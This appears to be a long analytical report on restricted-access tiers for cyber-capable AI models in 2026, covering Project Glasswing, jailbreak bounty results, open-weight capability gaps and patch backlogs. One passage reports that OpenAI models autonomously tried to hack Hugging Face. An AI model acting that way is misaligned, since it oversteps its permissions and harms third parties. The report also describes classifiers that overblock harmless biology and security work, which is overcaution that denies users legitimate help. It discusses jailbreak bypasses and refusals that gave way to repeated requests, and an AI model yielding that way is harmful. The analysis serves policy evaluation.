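Most people who use a frontier model never apply for special access, so much also depends on how hard Fable's classifiers are to bypass.

Before the June launch, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Participants found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. Outside testing organisations had not found one either, although the UK institute made progress towards one during a brief initial testing period. Fable complied with none of another partner's harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection, even when the partner disguised them with one of 30 publicly known bypass techniques.

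These results are good, but 1,000 hours is not very long. If testers find nothing in 1,000 hours, and success is equally likely in every hour, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about three successes per 1,000 hours. A gang of ten working full time would put in 1,000 hours in two and a half weeks. The gang might be less skilled than the bounty hunters, and Anthropic could close its accounts before it succeeded. But the UK institute's quick progress suggests that a skilled team can achieve more in a short time than the bounty results imply.

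Anthropic wrote that preventing every universal jailbreak of Fable was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale. The Amazon bypass that led to the June shutdown was consistent with this, since it unlocked only work that weaker models could also do. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the US government's testing body, agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong both before and after the repair. However, CAISI reportedly judged one set of changes inadequate during the negotiations.

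OpenAI publishes a different measure, the share of requests its models refuse in its own set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker would need only eight attempts for a better than even chance of at least one success, so a refusal rate means little without monitoring that detects repeated attempts. OpenAI refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and its monitoring systems can now take more of those users' activity into account.

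The two companies can't be ranked by these figures because the bounty measured whether people could find one method that worked broadly, while OpenAI measured how often a model refused individual requests from a fixed set.

### What the safeguards cost honest users

A developer can make a classifier harder to bypass by having it block more harmless requests. Anthropic calls this a safety margin. The classifier blocks clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and some that are probably harmless. A minor bypass often unlocks only the probably harmless ones. For Fable 5, Anthropic made this margin much larger than in any earlier release.

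Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the margin was largest in biology, where waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. A commentary on the model's technical documentation, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the safeguards "overeager" and "not especially precise".

Anthropic made the classifiers more precise over the following months. In August it rewrote the rules used to train its biology classifier, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked.

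By September, interventions had fallen by about 85% in biology and 60% in cybersecurity. Fable 5.2 reduced them again in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests and about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. If all these cuts applied equally to the same users, the cybersecurity safeguards would intervene about 16% as often as at launch, and the biology safeguards about 9% as often. These figures are rough because Anthropic measured the changes across different sets of products.

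The large drop in blocks could mean that the safeguards became more precise or that they became weaker. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, for which it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Less outside evidence is available than in June. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the UK institute did not test the model behind Fable 5.1 before its release.

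### Failures of the restricted tier

In the first known failure of a restricted tier, people gained access without going through the vetting process. Bloomberg reported on 21 April that unauthorized users were accessing Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to roughly 50 carefully chosen organisations. A few members of a private channel on the chat service Discord had reportedly got in on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, with the help of details from a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train AI models.

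The screening example counts only people who apply, so it leaves out this kind of failure. Suppose 200 approved organisations each give 50 employees access, and each employee has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of losing control of an account. About ten accounts would leak in a year, twice the number of malicious applicants who got past the check. Better vetting would not stop these leaks. Preventing them takes measures such as approved devices, lists of permitted internet addresses and frequent key changes, which OpenAI and Anthropic now require of some customers.

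There seems to be no confirmed public case of a vetted customer, or someone who passed the checks with a false identity, using a restricted model for an attack. This is mildly encouraging, but the developers hold most of the evidence, and a company that discovered such a case would have commercial reasons to keep quiet. A careful attacker might also use the model only to find a flaw, then carry out the attack with ordinary tools. The victim could not tell that a restricted model had helped.

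Access tiers also don't prevent attacks that a model carries out without a malicious user. In July, OpenAI models autonomously tried to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight off the attack, with considerable effort. Vetting customers would not have helped, because the problem was the models' own behaviour.

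### How far behind are open-weight models?

Someone turned away by Anthropic or OpenAI can use an open-weight model instead, so how much misuse a tier prevents depends on how much less capable open-weight models are than the restricted ones.

In July, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute tested the models on 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for people with little security knowledge to problems for experts, and on simulated attacks on whole networks. On the short tasks, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, one of the simulated network attacks, it got about as far as a closed model released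 almost seven months earlier. The institute considered the network results weaker evidence, because it had fewer of them and could not tell whether a model that stalled lacked hacking skill or long-term planning.

Safeguards barely slowed the testers down. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model, occasionally refused a task but complied after the testers repeated the request a few times. A long run on the network test cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with roughly $85 for the closed models they resembled.

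In July it was unclear whether open-weight models would also match the large jump in hacking skill that Mythos Preview had brought in April. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 that month, and British and American government testers examined it together (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that Kimi K3, given initial access to the network, completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack, in one of ten attempts. On a separate set of 41 tasks, the leading American models produced a full exploit, which makes the target run the attacker's own code, on 20 tasks, while Kimi K3 produced none.

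Moonshot narrowed the difference within months. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found that Moonshot's next model matched Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger defences than The Last Ones. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. The institute concluded that the gap had broadly held since July. Neither model completed the institute's hardest range.

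| When | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gives selected partners Mythos Preview |
| June | Anthropic gives them Mythos 5, which it describes as comparable or somewhat stronger |
| July | Kimi K3 completes The Last Ones once in ten attempts |
| November | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performs about as well as Mythos 5 on the new ranges |

By this measure, Anthropic's restrictions kept Mythos-level attack skills from the general public for about seven months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. If the gap stays at four to seven months, downloadable models will match it between January and April 2027. This is only a projection from past models, and a developer could break the pattern by keeping its weights private.

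In October, Moonshot announced that it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive hacking abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The model still matched Mythos 5 on the institute's ranges, so the reduction either was small or affected skills that the ranges do not test.

The model's size is a more practical obstacle for amateurs. Kimi K3.1 Pro has around 3 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.5 terabytes, so holding them requires at least 19 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At $2 per chip-hour, renting those chips costs $38 an hour. A ransomware gang could easily afford that, though a teenager might not pay it for long.

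All these results concern hacking, and the institute warned against using its July tests to draw conclusions about other abilities. An open-weight model that is five months behind in cybersecurity could be further behind in biology, or closer, so the biology tiers may delay misuse by a different amount of time.

### What small models can already do

Some critics of Mythos argue that attackers do not need to wait for a model as strong. In April the security company AISLE took a flaw that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview and gave the relevant code to eight open models. All eight found the flaw, including the smallest, which used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens (word fragments).

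AISLE had made the task much easier by picking out the code first. Someone searching an entire operating system has to work out which few lines among millions to examine. A model that called every piece of code suspicious would also have passed, so the result means little without figures for how often the same models raise false alarms about sound code. The test does show that small models can recognise some serious flaws when given the relevant code, and an attacker could try to find such flaws cheaply with software that feeds the models one piece of code after another.

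Finding a flaw also does less harm than turning it into a working attack, and the evidence suggests that restricted models have a larger lead in writing attacks than in finding flaws. Anthropic tested its models on 1,829 publicly known vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them, while Opus 5.5, a less capable model running with its safeguards disabled, rediscovered 81.3%. On the July exploit tasks, by contrast, the best American models succeeded 20 times out of 41 and the open-weight models never succeeded. Restricting exploit writing therefore withholds a capability that was hard to get elsewhere, at least in the summer, while restricting the search for flaws withholds much less and inconveniences honest programmers. This supports Anthropic's decision in September to let Fable look for vulnerabilities in source code while still blocking requests for exploits.

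### Delay, cost and traceability

The best-measured benefit of access tiers is that they delay attackers from getting a restricted model's capabilities. Government testers have compared open-weight and restricted models on the same tasks several times, and mostly found that the open-weight models were four to seven months behind. That is the delay for attackers who rely on open-weight models. It can be much shorter for someone with a stolen login, as the Discord group showed, and longer for someone without the money or skill to run a very large model. In the screening example, the developer stopped 45 malicious people, but those willing to wait until next spring are only delayed, and how useful that delay is depends on what defenders do in the meantime.

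With tiers, misuse also takes more work and money. A bug bounty that found no universal jailbreak after 1,000 hours suggests that bypassing Fable takes considerable skilled work, and Astra's higher refusal rate also suggests that misuse is harder. But these tests measure hours and percentages under conditions the developer chose. No published test measures the total work and money an attack takes, which is what criminals care about. That total includes replacing banned accounts, buying stolen identities and checking whether the answers work. The tests also provide little evidence about criminals who give up early and use phishing emails instead. Deterring these criminals may be the most common way that safeguards prevent AI misuse.

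The least-measured benefit is traceability, the ability to find out afterwards who used a model for what. Restricted customers give the developer a name and usually an employer, and Anthropic normally keeps traffic from its Mythos-class models for 30 days. Someone running Kimi K3.1 Pro on their own chips leaves no such record with Moonshot. In principle, traceability should deter insiders at approved companies, who have careers to lose. But it works only if the developer notices the misuse before deleting the records, and Bloomberg's report on the Discord group came two weeks after the group first got in. This benefit would be much easier to judge if the companies published how many restricted accounts they had suspended, how long detection took and how many cases they had passed to the police.

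Developers could also measure how well their vetting works. Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers to test firms that register companies, and a developer could hire researchers to test its own programme the same way. Some would apply with convincing false papers, and others would be honest specialists with no institution. The share of each group admitted would replace the invented 90% and 5% with measured figures, and would show whether requiring more paperwork stops criminals or mostly stops people who work alone.

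## Did early access make software safer?

Anthropic kept Mythos-level hacking skills from the general public for about seven months, a delay that was useful only if defenders spent it fixing software. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May. Open-source projects have moved much more slowly. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to them and knew of patches for 629.

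### The argument for a head start

Researchers proposed something like Project Glasswing almost a year before it began. In May 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a report on differential access, its term for shaping who gets AI hacking tools so that they help defenders more than attackers.

The report argues that developers have paid too much attention to how criminals might misuse a capability and too little to whether important defenders could safely use it. Refusing everyone does not protect defenders for long, because attackers can turn to open-weight models, steal a restricted model or, if they work for a government, build their own. Defenders would then face these tools without having had any themselves. The report offers developers three approaches.

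| Approach | When it fits | Who gets the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | The capability is low-risk, or attackers already have it | As many defenders as possible, sometimes with funding |
| Manage Access | The risk is medium or high | Vetted defenders, with fuller access for those best able to handle it |
| Deny by Default | A small criminal group could gain the abilities of a state | A select few, or only the developer and governments |

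To choose between them, a developer first rates the model's hacking skills on a seven-level scale, from no skill to the level of a well-resourced state. The model's overall rating is its highest score in any area. The developer then decides what it most wants to protect and assesses each defender's maturity (whether it can use the model well and keep it secure) and criticality (how much damage an attack on it would do to others).

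The report gives four examples. Energy-sector security startups could get early access and financial support. Vetted independent researchers could ask for exploits that the model refuses to write for other people. A small group of "keystone" companies could search their own widely used software for flaws. Owners of the most dangerous models could keep them to themselves and run simulated attacks on defenders' behalf.

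Glasswing closely resembles the keystone group. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) noted that the report they had helped write named Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation as possible members. All three became Glasswing partners.

The 2025 report acknowledges that it contains little threat modelling, which is the analysis of which attackers would use a model, against whom and at what cost. It uses test scores as a stand-in for danger and concedes that any particular level of restriction is hard to justify without better threat models. It is also hard to know how long a head start needs to be. A month might be enough for a browser that updates itself, but not for a power station that installs updates once a year.

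### What the figures count

In Anthropic's best-known result, about 50 Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the project's first weeks, mostly in their own software. Cloudflare, which helps run and protect websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Anthropic did not publish how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed, and it withheld most details so that attackers could not exploit the flaws.

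The Mozilla result is stronger evidence of safer software because it is a count of fixes. Mozilla also found over ten times as many vulnerabilities as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier Firefox release. But its engineers can change the browser's code, and most copies of Firefox update automatically, so few organisations are as well placed to benefit.

The much lower figures for fixes come from Anthropic's own scans of open-source software. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the records of these scans for VulnCheck, a company that sells data about vulnerabilities, nearly five months after Glasswing began. Of 26,153 findings, 10.5% had reached Anthropic's disclosure ledger and 202 (0.8%) were marked as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patches, which would make the share 1.6%, and Garrity could not reconcile the two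 counts.

Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, pointed out that "disclosed" here means reported privately to a project's maintainers. The 26,153 findings are candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as distinct crashes or suspected vulnerabilities that Claude produces, before anyone has checked them. Some are not real flaws, so maintainers have fixed more than 0.8% of the real flaws, though nobody knows how much more.

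None of these percentages applies to the partners' 10,000 flaws. If only 1% of those had been fixed, the total would be about 100, fewer than Mozilla fixed in a single release.

| Anthropic's open-source scans | 22 May | Late August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,500, by Garrity's count | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 421 | 629 |

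Between May and late August, Claude produced about 230 new candidates a week, and maintainers patched about 24 flaws a week. Over the next ten weeks, candidates rose about fivefold, to 1,200 a week, while patches fell slightly, to about 21. Patches come later than findings, so the increase in candidates may not have led to more patches yet. Anthropic may also miss patches that maintainers release without an announcement. At 21 patches a week, the 4,458 reported flaws without a known patch would take about four years to fix, if all of them needed fixing.

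### How a head start gets lost

Finding a flaw is the first of five steps needed before anyone is safer, and Mythos greatly speeds up that step. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) describes how two of the foundation's teams used Mythos 5 to scan 230 software repositories in three days in August. The foundation then had to pass the findings to the projects that owned the code, and those projects were still working on fixes when the foundation published its account.

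The second step is validation, in which someone reproduces the problem, checks that it is a security flaw and judges how serious it is. By November, the six outside firms that Anthropic uses had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94% of them. This high rate may not hold for other findings, because the firms prioritise the most serious ones. The 94% also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. Results were worse for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Garrity recounts that of five flaws Mythos reported in curl, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability.

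Claude also tends to rate flaws as more serious than maintainers do. Among findings that both had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. By May, outside reviewers had checked 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos rated high or critical, and they agreed with that rating for 62.4%.

Maintainers usually know more than Claude about how people use their software, including whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, but they may also have reason to play down flaws in their own work. Their ratings mostly come from published advisories, so comparing them with Claude's covers only a small and unusual part of the findings. Still, if Claude marks nine in ten flaws as urgent, its ratings barely help a maintainer decide which to fix first.

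The third step, disclosure, also has a backlog. By November, the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of these had gone to maintainers as reviewed reports. Some of the others were duplicates, but Anthropic says it also lacks the capacity to report many real bugs. It sent another 3,225 findings directly to maintainers, without outside review. Delays are a problem because other people are searching the same code. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched by the time Anthropic reported them.

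Maintainers then have to write a patch and test that it doesn't break anything. In May, Anthropic said this took two weeks on average for a serious bug, and some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. Companies can patch their own code much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, over 20 times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by then. They did this with Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale. For these companies, having staff who could change the code mattered more than access to Mythos.

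Anthropic's count of patches does not show how many people have installed them. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices, that would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake website for a bank. The library's developers fixed it, but a router or industrial controller that contains an old copy of wolfSSL remains vulnerable until its manufacturer issues an update and its owner installs it. Publishing a patch can even increase the danger for people who are slow to install it, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw.

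Suppose attackers get an equivalent model 210 days after defenders do. Mythos finds a flaw on the first day, but review takes 90 days and reporting the flaw takes another 30. The maintainer then takes 14 days to patch it, and a hospital takes 60 days to install the patch. The hospital is safe after 194 days, 16 days before attackers get their model. If the review takes a month longer, attackers get their model two weeks before the hospital is safe. A faster scanner would not help, because the search took almost no time.

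### Has early access prevented attacks?

Fixing a flaw matters most when attackers would otherwise have used it, but there is little evidence about how often they would have. In July, *Cyber Apocalypse Overblown?* (McCann, 2026) reported VulnCheck's finding that attackers had rarely exploited flaws discovered with AI. Early access may have helped defenders fix those flaws in time, but attackers may also never have found them, or already had easier ways in. The study also predates Moonshot's open-weight release in November, so it cannot show what happens once defenders' head start is over.

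In October, when it launched a broader programme, the Cyber Mission, Anthropic (2026) wrote of Glasswing that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It blamed the steps that come after finding vulnerabilities, since finding them had become easier than ever.

Early access has probably made some important software safer, and Firefox is the clearest case. For open-source software as a whole, the gains so far are small compared with the number of flaws that still need attention. When Moonshot published its model's weights, about seven in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported had no known patch. Moonshot's model may not be able to find the same flaws in source code, but maintainers can't rely on that.

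### Who was left out?

The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* names the foundation and ten large American companies, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, as the organisations that Anthropic brought together at the launch. Anthropic's focus on widely used software left out most small firms and local services, and most countries still had no member after the June expansion.

The Linux and Apache foundations, which support volunteer maintainers, had access to Mythos. Most individual maintainers only received bug reports from Glasswing, so the project increased their workload before giving them a tool to manage it.

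Ee and Kraprayoon argue that access to a model would not be enough for many of the organisations left out. A hospital or water utility often has old equipment, strict rules about changing it and few security staff. Security companies have little incentive to build products for such a small and varied market. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to identify which services most need help, pay for tools that suit them and send engineers to install those tools. They cite an American research programme that is spending more than $40 million on automated patching for hospitals.

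Anthropic has begun to offer some help of this kind through its Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which gives 11 security and consulting firms access to Claude models and Anthropic's engineers so that they can protect power, water and transport systems. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* that the company had also offered models and technical support to more than half of US states. It is not yet clear how many states accepted or what they fixed.

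For open-source software, Anthropic's main contribution is the $35 million Defender Advantage Fund. TNW (2026) interpreted the fund as a response to flaws being found faster than they could be patched. It supports patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and fixes in ways other projects can copy, and redesigning software to resist whole classes of attack. In August, Anthropic planned to start with a few large pilot grants.

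The fund's Claude credits can pay for scans and draft patches but not for maintainers' time. Anthropic has given much less in cash, about $4 million, to open-source security organisations. The credits may still save maintainers time if Claude's patches need only a quick check. Anthropic does not appear to have published any results from the fund.

OSS Scanner, which launched on 8 October, addresses the wait for validation. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that projects can sign up for free, regular scans by the company's strongest models. The service borrows its entry criteria from OSS-Fuzz, an older testing service that Google helped create for widely used or critical projects, so a small project may not qualify.

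Each report includes a demonstration of the flaw, an explanation and suggested fixes. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) notes that no person checks the reports first. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic for everything it had found, reviewed or not, and they will now hear about flaws sooner. They will also have to weed out the false alarms, which moves the validation work from paid security firms to people who may be volunteers. Because projects choose to join, the service should at least avoid flooding those that cannot cope. It is too early to judge the results. Anthropic's November figures came out less than four weeks after the launch and do not separate OSS Scanner's reports from Anthropic's other reports.

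### Are excluded defenders worse off?

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that tiers mainly hurt "defenders not lucky enough to be selected". Attackers can use open-weight models whatever Anthropic decides, while a small bank has to wait for permission to use the best scanner. R Street also thinks equal access would favour defenders. A bank can search its own source code, which outsiders usually can't see, and once it patches a flaw, attackers can no longer use it.

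R Street argues that the restriction withheld little from attackers, since the public model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% on a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, against 83.1% for Mythos Preview. But if the public model was nearly as good, excluded defenders didn't lose much either. R Street could answer that defenders had to work within safeguards that attackers could avoid by using open-weight models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its public models block most cybersecurity work.

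Supporters of Glasswing reply that organisations can benefit from Mythos without having access to it. Nearly every company depends on shared software, so when a partner fixes a flaw in an operating system or a common library, the fix also protects customers outside the project. Anthropic said in May that fixes to its partners' code reduced the risk for billions of people. If nobody at a local clinic knows how to use a powerful model, one Microsoft update protects the clinic more than access to the model would.

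How much early access helps depends on whether vendors release patches and users install them. A clinic that never installs the update gets no protection, and attackers may have learned about the flaw from the patch. Fixes to shared software also do not protect against flaws in a company's own code, badly configured servers or stolen passwords.

Whether exclusion leaves a defender worse off also depends on the alternative. Compared with nobody having Mythos, most outsiders probably gain a little from the shared fixes. If Anthropic had released it to everyone without safeguards, outsiders would have had a better scanner but faced many more capable attackers. A water utility with no security staff would almost certainly have been worse off under such a release. A small software company with good engineers might have been better off, since it could have searched and patched its own code immediately.

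R Street's complaint therefore applies most strongly to small software companies and independent researchers. Anthropic partly addressed it in September by letting Fable users search source code for vulnerabilities, about five months after the first Glasswing partners could do so with Mythos.

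## How does privileged access become a commercial advantage?

A small software company that Anthropic left out of Project Glasswing may have lost customers to a larger competitor that had access to Mythos. No published study has measured how access to a restricted model affects a company's sales, profits or market share.

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, came closest to measuring a commercial advantage. He compared 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from its models. In the six months after the April launch, the Glasswing firms' vulnerability disclosures rose about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', or roughly 36 extra disclosures per firm each month. They took no longer than before to fix flaws that outsiders reported. This is evidence of better security work, but finding more flaws doesn't necessarily win a company contracts,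 and some buyers may even take a longer list of flaws as a sign of a worse product.

### Lead time over rivals

Most Glasswing firms compete with Western companies, not Chinese router makers. Mosk also compared the partners with 26 large non-Chinese firms, nine of them cybersecurity vendors, up to May, just before Anthropic widened access. The partners' disclosures rose about 40% relative to those of these firms. This estimate is less certain than the one from the comparison with Chinese firms and covers only the first two months, but it is the best evidence that access raised partners' disclosures relative to those of their direct competitors.

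The head start was longer than the gap between the launch dates. Anthropic said in April that many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks, and Mosk found that their disclosures began to rise in March. The partners therefore had about three months with a Mythos-class model before Fable 5 came out. Developers get an even earlier start. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* noted that the public got Fable at least two months after Anthropic finished training it, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes extensive internal use before the release.

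Early access to a model gives partners a lasting commercial advantage if they win customers before rivals get an equivalent model and keep those customers afterward. Contract data could show whether this has happened, but none is public. Even if the data showed such gains, early access to Mythos might not be the cause, because Anthropic chose partners that were already among the largest software producers.

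A long lead time is not in itself a sign of commercial motives. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theory paper, calculated that the best length for defenders' exclusive access to Mythos Preview was about 168 days. Counted from the April launch, that period would have ended on 22 September, the month Anthropic let Fable users search source code for flaws.

### Experience and tools

Partners also had time to learn which code to scan first and how to get findings to the engineers who could fix them. That knowledge stays useful after everyone has the model.

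Mosk's monthly figures fit this explanation. Relative to the Chinese firms, the partners' disclosures were about 27% higher in the first month of access, 68% higher in the second, and between 62% and 189% higher in later months. Learning would produce this pattern, but so would the release of Mythos 5 in June, or the usual delay between finding a flaw and publishing it. A better test, which nobody appears to have published, would give the same model to organisations that joined in April and to those that joined in October, and check whether the early group still did better.

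### A product that rivals cannot match

In June, Axios left open whether companies with access would build products that others could not match. That probably depends on the product. Mythos Preview scored 57.2 points on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can write working exploits, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. That difference would matter more to a company that sells simulated attacks than to one that sells code scanning, because weaker models are much closer to Mythos at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

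The first partners received Mythos for defensive work on their own software and on open-source software, apparently not to sell products built on it. That changed in August, when SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* reported that security companies were building the model into their incident response and detection tools. Blind tests against competing products on the same code, or buyers who named Mythos as their reason for switching, would show whether these tools are better, but neither kind of evidence is public.

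Partners could benefit from their association with Anthropic before they had anything new to sell. Nikesh Arora, chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, wrote in April that Anthropic was helping to give defenders "the superior stack". Share prices offer some evidence of what investors thought, and the table combines figures from Webull's *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk* and CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*.

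| Company | Named as a launch partner | Change after Anthropic named partners | Change on 9 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Yes | +6.2% | −7.5% |
| Palo Alto Networks | Yes | Nearly +5% | −3.9% |
| Zscaler | No | No figure | −11.4% |
| SentinelOne | No | No figure | −5.4% |
| Cloudflare | No, but a partner by May | No figure | −8.6% |

Being named as partners seems to have helped the share prices of CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks for a day or two. But on 9 April, CrowdStrike's shares fell further than those of SentinelOne, which was not on the list. Five companies are too few to separate the effect of access from everything else that moves a share price. Shares in both partners had also fallen in late March, when news of Mythos first leaked. Investors seem to have worried that AI developers would take business from the whole security industry, including the partners.

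### Banks with and without Mythos

JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners. Banks rarely sell software, so they would benefit from access to Mythos through fewer outages, lower fraud losses or cheaper cyber insurance. No published study compares banks with and without access on any of these measures. Mosk's data are of little use for studying banks, because banks write much of their software for internal use and seldom publish its flaws.

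It is hard to say which banks were excluded. Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley reportedly began testing Mythos in April after US officials urged them to. The divide with Europe was clearer, as some banks there had no access. The French developer Mistral responded by starting work on its own model.

### Start-ups and independent researchers

A large customer could turn down a security start-up for not having access to Mythos. The start-up may also struggle to pay for the background checks and dedicated devices that Anthropic's higher tiers require, or to learn the government's unpublished criteria for trusted partners. These disadvantages are plausible, but there is no public data on whether start-ups without access raised less money or lost more contracts.

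There is better evidence about independent researchers, who earn money from bug bounties. Mosk followed 7,237 of them. After the launch, compared with researchers who had never worked on Glasswing firms' code, those who had previously worked only on that code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese companies' code. They were no more likely to stop reporting flaws altogether. Meanwhile, the number of flaws that the average Glasswing firm's own staff found and the firm published rose from about 4 a month to 32.

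Mythos seems to have pushed researchers towards other companies' software without driving them out of the market. The change was small for each person. Researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing code reported about one fewer flaw in that code every two years. Part of the decline may have begun before the launch. Mosk did not measure income, so a researcher could have stayed just as busy but earned less.

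### Dependence on the gatekeeper

A security firm that builds a service on Mythos depends on Anthropic's approval, which Anthropic can withdraw at its sole discretion. Signs of this dependence would include firms paying for a backup supplier or warning clients in contracts that a service might stop. Firms might also avoid criticising Anthropic in public, though that would be hard to detect.

After the June export order, some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 while partners abroad were still waiting. A European security firm could have lost a contract to an American competitor that summer solely because it lacked the model. Whether any did is unknown, but researchers could study it, because the order cut off access for reasons unrelated to how well any customer was doing.

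### What the gatekeeper can see

Anthropic sells security software itself, and it normally stores 30 days of traffic from its Mythos-class models. Another security company's prompts could reveal how its product works, who its clients are and which features it plans to add. The company's application for access may reveal even more, because a firm in the Cyber Verification Program needs Anthropic's approval for each product it wants to sell, and so may have to describe a product it hasn't released.

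Anthropic has promised to use the traffic only for safety, and there is no public evidence that it has copied a customer's idea. If it released a feature similar to a customer's, that would prove little, since competitors often have the same idea independently. An outside audit of Anthropic's access logs could check whether its product teams had seen customers' data.

### When the gatekeeper also competes

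Anthropic's own scanner, Claude Security, moved to Mythos 5 in August, about two months before security firms outside Anthropic's chosen group could apply to sell products based on the model. The ban on products that let customers write their own prompts limits misuse and also keeps more flexible competing products off the market.

Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, modelled when a developer profits from giving competitors a worse service than it gives its own product. The developer gains customers who leave the weakened competitors, but it loses revenue if those competitors stop buying access. Worse service pays when

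α × m × S × (1 − S + s) > p × ρ × η ÷ q

On the left, α is the share of a product's quality that comes from the AI model, m is the developer's profit margin on its own product, S is that product's market share, and s is each competitor's share. On the right, p is the price of access, ρ is the chance that a competitor enters the market, q is the quality of service, and η measures how strongly ρ depends on q.

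With Besanson's standard values for p, ρ and η, and q set at 0.5, the right side is 0.075. In this example, α is 0.75, m is 0.5 and each competitor has 10% of the market. If the developer's own product has 20%, the left side is 0.0675, so the developer does better by treating competitors well. If its share is 40%, the left side is 0.105, so the developer does better by giving them worse service. The incentive to give competitors worse service therefore grows with the market share of the developer's own product.

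Besanson treats restricted tiers as a separate method of exclusion, which becomes more profitable as the restricted model's lead grows and as more customers go without it. He estimated Mythos's lead in cybersecurity at 25% to 40%. The ExploitBench scores fit this estimate, since GPT-5.5 scored 29% below Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 scored 33% below. His numbers illustrate incentives and do not measure behaviour. He also accepts that a restricted release can benefit society if the capability is dangerous enough.

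Besanson thought the risk of Anthropic favouring its own products was greatest in programming tools. Claude Code had 54% of that market and competed with products such as Cursor and Replit that used the same Claude API. In April, he knew of no public evidence that Anthropic favoured its own tool. An auditor could check by comparing the speed, features and context length (how much text the model can consider at once) that each product gets.

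### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

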